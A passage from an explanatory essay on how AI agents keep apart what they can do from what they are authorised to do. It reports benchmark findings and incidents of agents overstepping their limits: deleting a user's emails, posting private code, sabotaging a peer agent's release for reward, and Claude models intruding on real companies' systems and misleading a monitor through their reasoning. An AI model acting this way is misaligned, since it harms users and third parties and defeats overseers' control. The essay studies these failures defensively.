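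Short-term coordination in the air is less developed. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) points out that current traffic management concepts don't specify the radio channel, message format or authentication that drones would need to coordinate directly. Two existing broadcast systems, ADS-B and Remote ID, help others track or identify an aircraft, but they were not designed to carry authenticated commitments, such as one drone's promise to wait for another.

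## Do current AI agents keep what they can do apart from what they are authorised to do?

A drone operator in U-space has a flight authorisation that is separate from the record of where its drone is. An AI agent built on a language model usually has no separate record of what it is authorised to do. Its principal describes a task in a sentence or two and gives it tools that can do much more than the task requires. The agent has to infer from the wording which uses of those tools are authorised. Tang and colleagues found assistants promising things that none of their tools could do. Here the tools can perform the action, but the agent might not be authorised to take it.

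In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. It returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few emails. The deleted emails were only promotions, so she has lost nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions. The agent acted as if being able to delete her emails meant it was allowed to.

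### A contract for each task

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to measure how often this happens. It describes each task by an authorisation contract with three parts:

- I, the principal's instruction
- C, a list of completion criteria
- O, a list of actions outside the authorisation

An agent completes the task if it meets at least one criterion in C, and it exceeds its authorisation if it takes at least one action in O. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent posts the user's sensitive code in a forum reply, then reports the correct fix. It has completed the task, but the user never authorised it to post from their account.

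A contract for an agent that drives robot B might have the instruction "get B to the west end". The only criterion in C would be B's arrival, and the only action in O would be entering the corridor without a grant. B can arrive with or without a grant, so a score based on arrival alone would count either trip as a success.

The benchmark starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. The researchers varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure to produce 286 tasks in ten areas, from travel to healthcare. Every task puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. For example, the instruction may be vague, an urgent item may appear next to the assigned ones, or the authorised route may take more steps than a shortcut. In 118 tasks the pressure is malicious, as when an approval is forged.

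The test environment never blocks the actions in O, so the agent always has technical access to them. The environment also leaves an authorised way to finish the task. The agent can ask a simulated user for guidance. The user refuses any action in O that the agent proposes, but doesn't volunteer where the limits are.

### About one run in five

Zhang and colleagues tested four models at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, the programs that pass a model its instructions and carry out its tool calls. Each of the 24 combinations attempted every task once, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the logs.

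The agents exceeded their authorisation in 1,315 runs (19.2%). The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. It was almost the same when the agent finished the job (19.1%) as when it didn't (19.7%), so a developer cannot use task completion as a sign that an agent kept within its limits.

More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

| Model | Exceeded authorisation, low effort | High effort |
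|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| All four | 19.3% | 19.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell by about three percentage points and Sonnet 5's rose by about three, so the two changes offset each other in the average. Both are statistically significant. Extra reasoning might help an agent notice a limit or find an argument for ignoring one, but the benchmark does not show which happened in these runs.

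Some tasks come in pairs that differ in a single respect. In 91 pairs, exceeding the authorisation causes direct harm in only one version. The agents exceeded it in 17.9% of runs where this caused direct harm and 20.8% of runs where it did not, a difference that may be due to chance. In another 87 pairs, one version has malicious pressure and the other has ordinary pressure. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 17.6% of runs under malicious pressure and 23.5% under ordinary pressure, so a developer who tested an agent only against attackers would miss many of its failures.

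Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with each combination. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of a violation, about 47% of these sets of three would contain at least one, but only 24.3% did. Unless the 30 tasks were unusually easy, this means the same agent tends to repeat its mistakes on a task, which looks more like a stable misreading of the instruction than a random slip.

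The measurement depends on how one reads the user's instructions. A human who checked 100 runs agreed with the judging model on 97. In one of the other three, the user had asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows, and the AI agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human considered these additions unauthorised, while the model classed them as harmless context. A stricter reader would probably find more violations in such runs. The model also checked only for the actions listed in O, so it could miss other violations.

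### Does asking the principal help?

In 31.8% of runs, the agents asked the simulated user something before completing the task. They exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of these runs and 21.6% of the others. This difference does not establish that agents would keep within their limits more often if developers made them ask.

But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked mostly on tasks where they would have done better anyway. Suppose B asks the controller for permission only at corridors with a "grant required" sign. B will enter without a grant less often at those corridors, even if the sign stops it and asking makes no difference. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the area of the task, the odds of a violation were still 40% lower in runs where the agent asked a question. That adjustment can't remove differences between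 tasks in the same area.

The order of events also complicates the comparison. The agent asked a question in 313 of the runs with a violation, but in 214 of these it asked only after it had first exceeded its authorisation, which was too late to prevent the violation. If we count those 214 as runs without a question, the violation rate is 4.9% with a question and 25.2% without, which makes asking look far more effective. But this comparison is biased in favour of asking, because an agent that oversteps at once has no chance to ask first.

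An experiment could reduce both problems by randomly choosing the runs in which the agent must ask before acting. It would still need real users, because the simulated user answers whenever an agent contacts it and never changes its mind. A real user may be busy or get into the habit of approving everything.

### Agents that share infrastructure

AuthorizationBench gives each agent its own task. In multi-agent planning, an agent may also have access to what belongs to its peers. For example, one program might dispatch robot A and another robot B, using a booking system that lets either program cancel any booking. Each program could then cancel the other robot's trip, even though it is responsible only for its own robot.

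*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes P, the set of actions the system lets an agent take, from D, the subset that its assignment covers. An agent violates its delegated scope if it changes something by taking an action that is in P but not in D. A program detects these violations from the logs and the written assignments, so the count doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

In the main experiment, two copies of the same model each prepare a software release. They compete for a limited pool of machines and have the same deadline. Each is responsible for its own release but can also cancel or restart the other's work. Kanchi varied three factors:

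- Reward: an agent's reward depends either on its own result or on how its result compares with its peer's.
- Listing: the actions the agent sees as candidates either include an action on the peer's release or leave it out.
- Payoff: the prompt either states what that action would achieve or doesn't.

Under the competitive reward, an agent with score S whose peer has score S′ receives

R = 50 + (S − S′)/2

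An agent on track to score 0 while its peer scores 100 will receive 0. If it ruins the peer's release, both score 0 and it receives 50, although it has completed nothing.

The three factors give eight conditions, and Kanchi ran 52 episodes of each with three models. The table shows how many episodes had a crossing. Each "not listed" row combines the two payoff conditions, neither of which had any crossings.

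| Reward | Action on the peer's release | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | listed with payoff | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | listed with payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the same tools and assignments throughout, whether or not the action was listed, so what they could do and what they were authorised to do never changed. Yet crossings rose from none to 52 of 52 for Sonnet 4.5. Competition and a stated payoff both increased crossings, but only when the list included the action.

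This result matters for anyone who connects a language model to a planner. A planner might list every action A can take, give each an expected value, and have the model choose one. If the list includes cancelling B's booking, this recreates the conditions in the last row of the table. A simple precaution is to remove any actions A isn't authorised to take before passing the list to the model.

The zeros do not show that listing is always necessary. In a smaller, earlier test, where the agents worked on a queue of security incidents, GLM-5 crossed in 1 of 10 episodes although its list did not contain the action. (Kanchi writes that no model did so, but the table of results includes that episode.) In the main experiment, GLM-5 also returned no text in about 30% of its calls in two of the conditions without listing, so some of its zeros may have occurred because it didn't respond. The agent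 that started behind never finished its own release, so the experiment doesn't show that agents gave up an authorised route that was working.

In tests separate from and smaller than the experiment in the table, two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not cross in any of 100 episodes. In the incident queue with competition, listing and a stated payoff, neither crossed in 10 episodes, while Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in 9 of 10. Ten episodes without a crossing are still compatible with a true crossing rate of up to about 26%, and Opus 5.5 may have avoided crossing partly because it treated the episodes as a possible test.

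The newer models' reasons for refusing are less reassuring than the zeros. About 88% of their refusals mentioned harm or fairness, and only about 28% mentioned ownership or scope. An agent that refuses because an action would hurt somebody may still take an unauthorised action that looks harmless, as Emily's agent did.

### Frameworks that check only the tool

The software around a model can also fail to separate what an agent can do from what it is authorised to do. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three frameworks that developers use to connect models to tools: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which gives agents access to a payment service.

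LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe toolkit all let a developer choose which tools an agent gets. When the model outputs a tool call, LangChain and LlamaIndex by default look up the tool by name and run it with the values in the call. LangChain usually also checks that the values have the right form. The Stripe toolkit limits the kinds of action available, and its access key limits them further. But by default, none of the three checks whether a particular call is authorised, given its amount or recipient. A developer who gives an agent a refund tool has in effect authorised every well-formed refund that the access key allows.

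The agent can then become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It reads emails and web pages written by people who have no authority over the account, and their text can influence which refund it requests. The equivalent in the corridor would be a gate that opens for any robot with a working transmitter, whether or not that robot is authorised.

To demonstrate the gap between what an agent can do and what it is authorised to do, Mellafe Zuvic sent LangChain's default code a request to pay a merchant's money into an unauthorised account in a simulated payment system. The request went through, but it failed when it had to pass ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's program, which checks each call against a list of permitted tools, recipients and amounts. The operator writes this list, and the model cannot change it. ScopeGate rejects any call that fails a check or causes an error.

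ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get round it, and all 29 unauthorised attempts by a model that could read the reason for each refusal and try again. The prepared attempts had exposed a fault in an earlier version, which accepted an amount that was not a number. One person designed both the program and the tests, so these results are weaker evidence than an independent evaluation would be.

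The finding about the frameworks is easier to verify because anyone can read the same code, but it covers only the default settings. Developers can add their own approval steps, and the audit does not show how many have. It also excludes any checks that Stripe's remote servers may run.

### Reachable, so in scope

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the models could look. A configuration error had given the models internet access, and according to the disclosure, they acted under "the false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope".

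An epistemic state can represent this error with two possible worlds. In both, the model can reach a company's system. In the actual world the company is not part of the exercise, and in the other it is. If the model's only link leads to the second world, it believes it is authorised. Further evidence that it can reach the system will not correct this belief, because it can do so in both worlds.

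Anthropic later revised this account in a longer assessment, writing that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to complete their task. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept calling the internet simulated despite strong evidence that it was real, so an honest mistake about scope does not adequately explain what Mythos 5 did.

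It better describes another model, Claude Opus 4.7. The model recognised that it had found a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's system and the company's name resembled the fictional target's. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with extra information and recorded how often the model continued to act on the company's system.

| Information added | Continued to act on the system |
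|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice from the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The record that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already believed it was. The notice about permission made a large difference, and in most of the remaining cases the model only read information.

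Anthropic also interrupted the replays to ask the model whether it was authorised, and it answered yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that the authorisation did not. Without being asked, the model questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of replays.

A reminder of the limits worked best when it was recent. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a message restating its scope came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when the message came three steps earlier. This result, like Santos-Grueiro's experiments, supports checking authority at every action.

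These replays involve a few unusual runs with edited histories, so the percentages are not estimates of how often deployed models make such mistakes. The replays do show that, at least for Opus 4.7, information about authorisation can change behaviour when information about the physical facts does not.

### Should the system enforce the limits?

Kanchi holds that an agent should keep to its assignment even when nothing stops it from doing more. Organisations grant access by role and seldom change it, but people's assignments can change every hour. An engineer who has access to restart any service is still expected to leave other teams' services alone. On this view, agents will always have more access than their tasks require, so they have to respect limits that no access system enforces. Anthropic similarly writes that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers of protection fail.

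Mellafe Zuvic argues that a model's request should never count as authorisation, because anything the model reads can alter the request. Kanchi also recommends enforcement for as long as models don't reliably respect their scope, and proposes a small program that compares each call with the agent's current assignment, without changing anyone's access rights.

Kanchi tested such a program on a version of the incident queue in which both agents could meet their deadlines. Without the program, Sonnet 4.5 crossed in 27 of 40 episodes, and the peer missed its deadline in 15. With it, both numbers fell to zero. The drop in crossings was guaranteed, because the program blocks exactly what the detector counts as a crossing, but the drop in missed deadlines shows that the peer benefited. A scope check will not prevent harm from actions that an agent is authorised to take.

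A program can enforce limits only as far as somebody can state them precisely enough for it to check. The controller's grant to A is easy to check because it specifies a robot, a corridor and a time. Emily's request is also manageable, since an agent that only has to make suggestions doesn't need a tool for deleting emails. The request to send show dates is harder to check because two careful readers disagreed about what it covered.

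For instructions like that one, something has to interpret what the principal meant. A second model could review each action, but it can also make mistakes. In Kanchi's tests, a smaller model that reviewed the calls stopped every crossing without blocking any legitimate call, by the study's main definition. However, the assignments named every resource, so the reviewer had little to interpret. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 run, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A reviewer may therefore do better if it sees an agent's actions but not its justifications for them.

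The corridor could need both methods. A gate can check whether B has a grant, so the site does not have to trust B's program on that point. If the controller also tells B not to hold up urgent deliveries, the gate cannot check whether B complies, and B has to work out or ask which deliveries are urgent.
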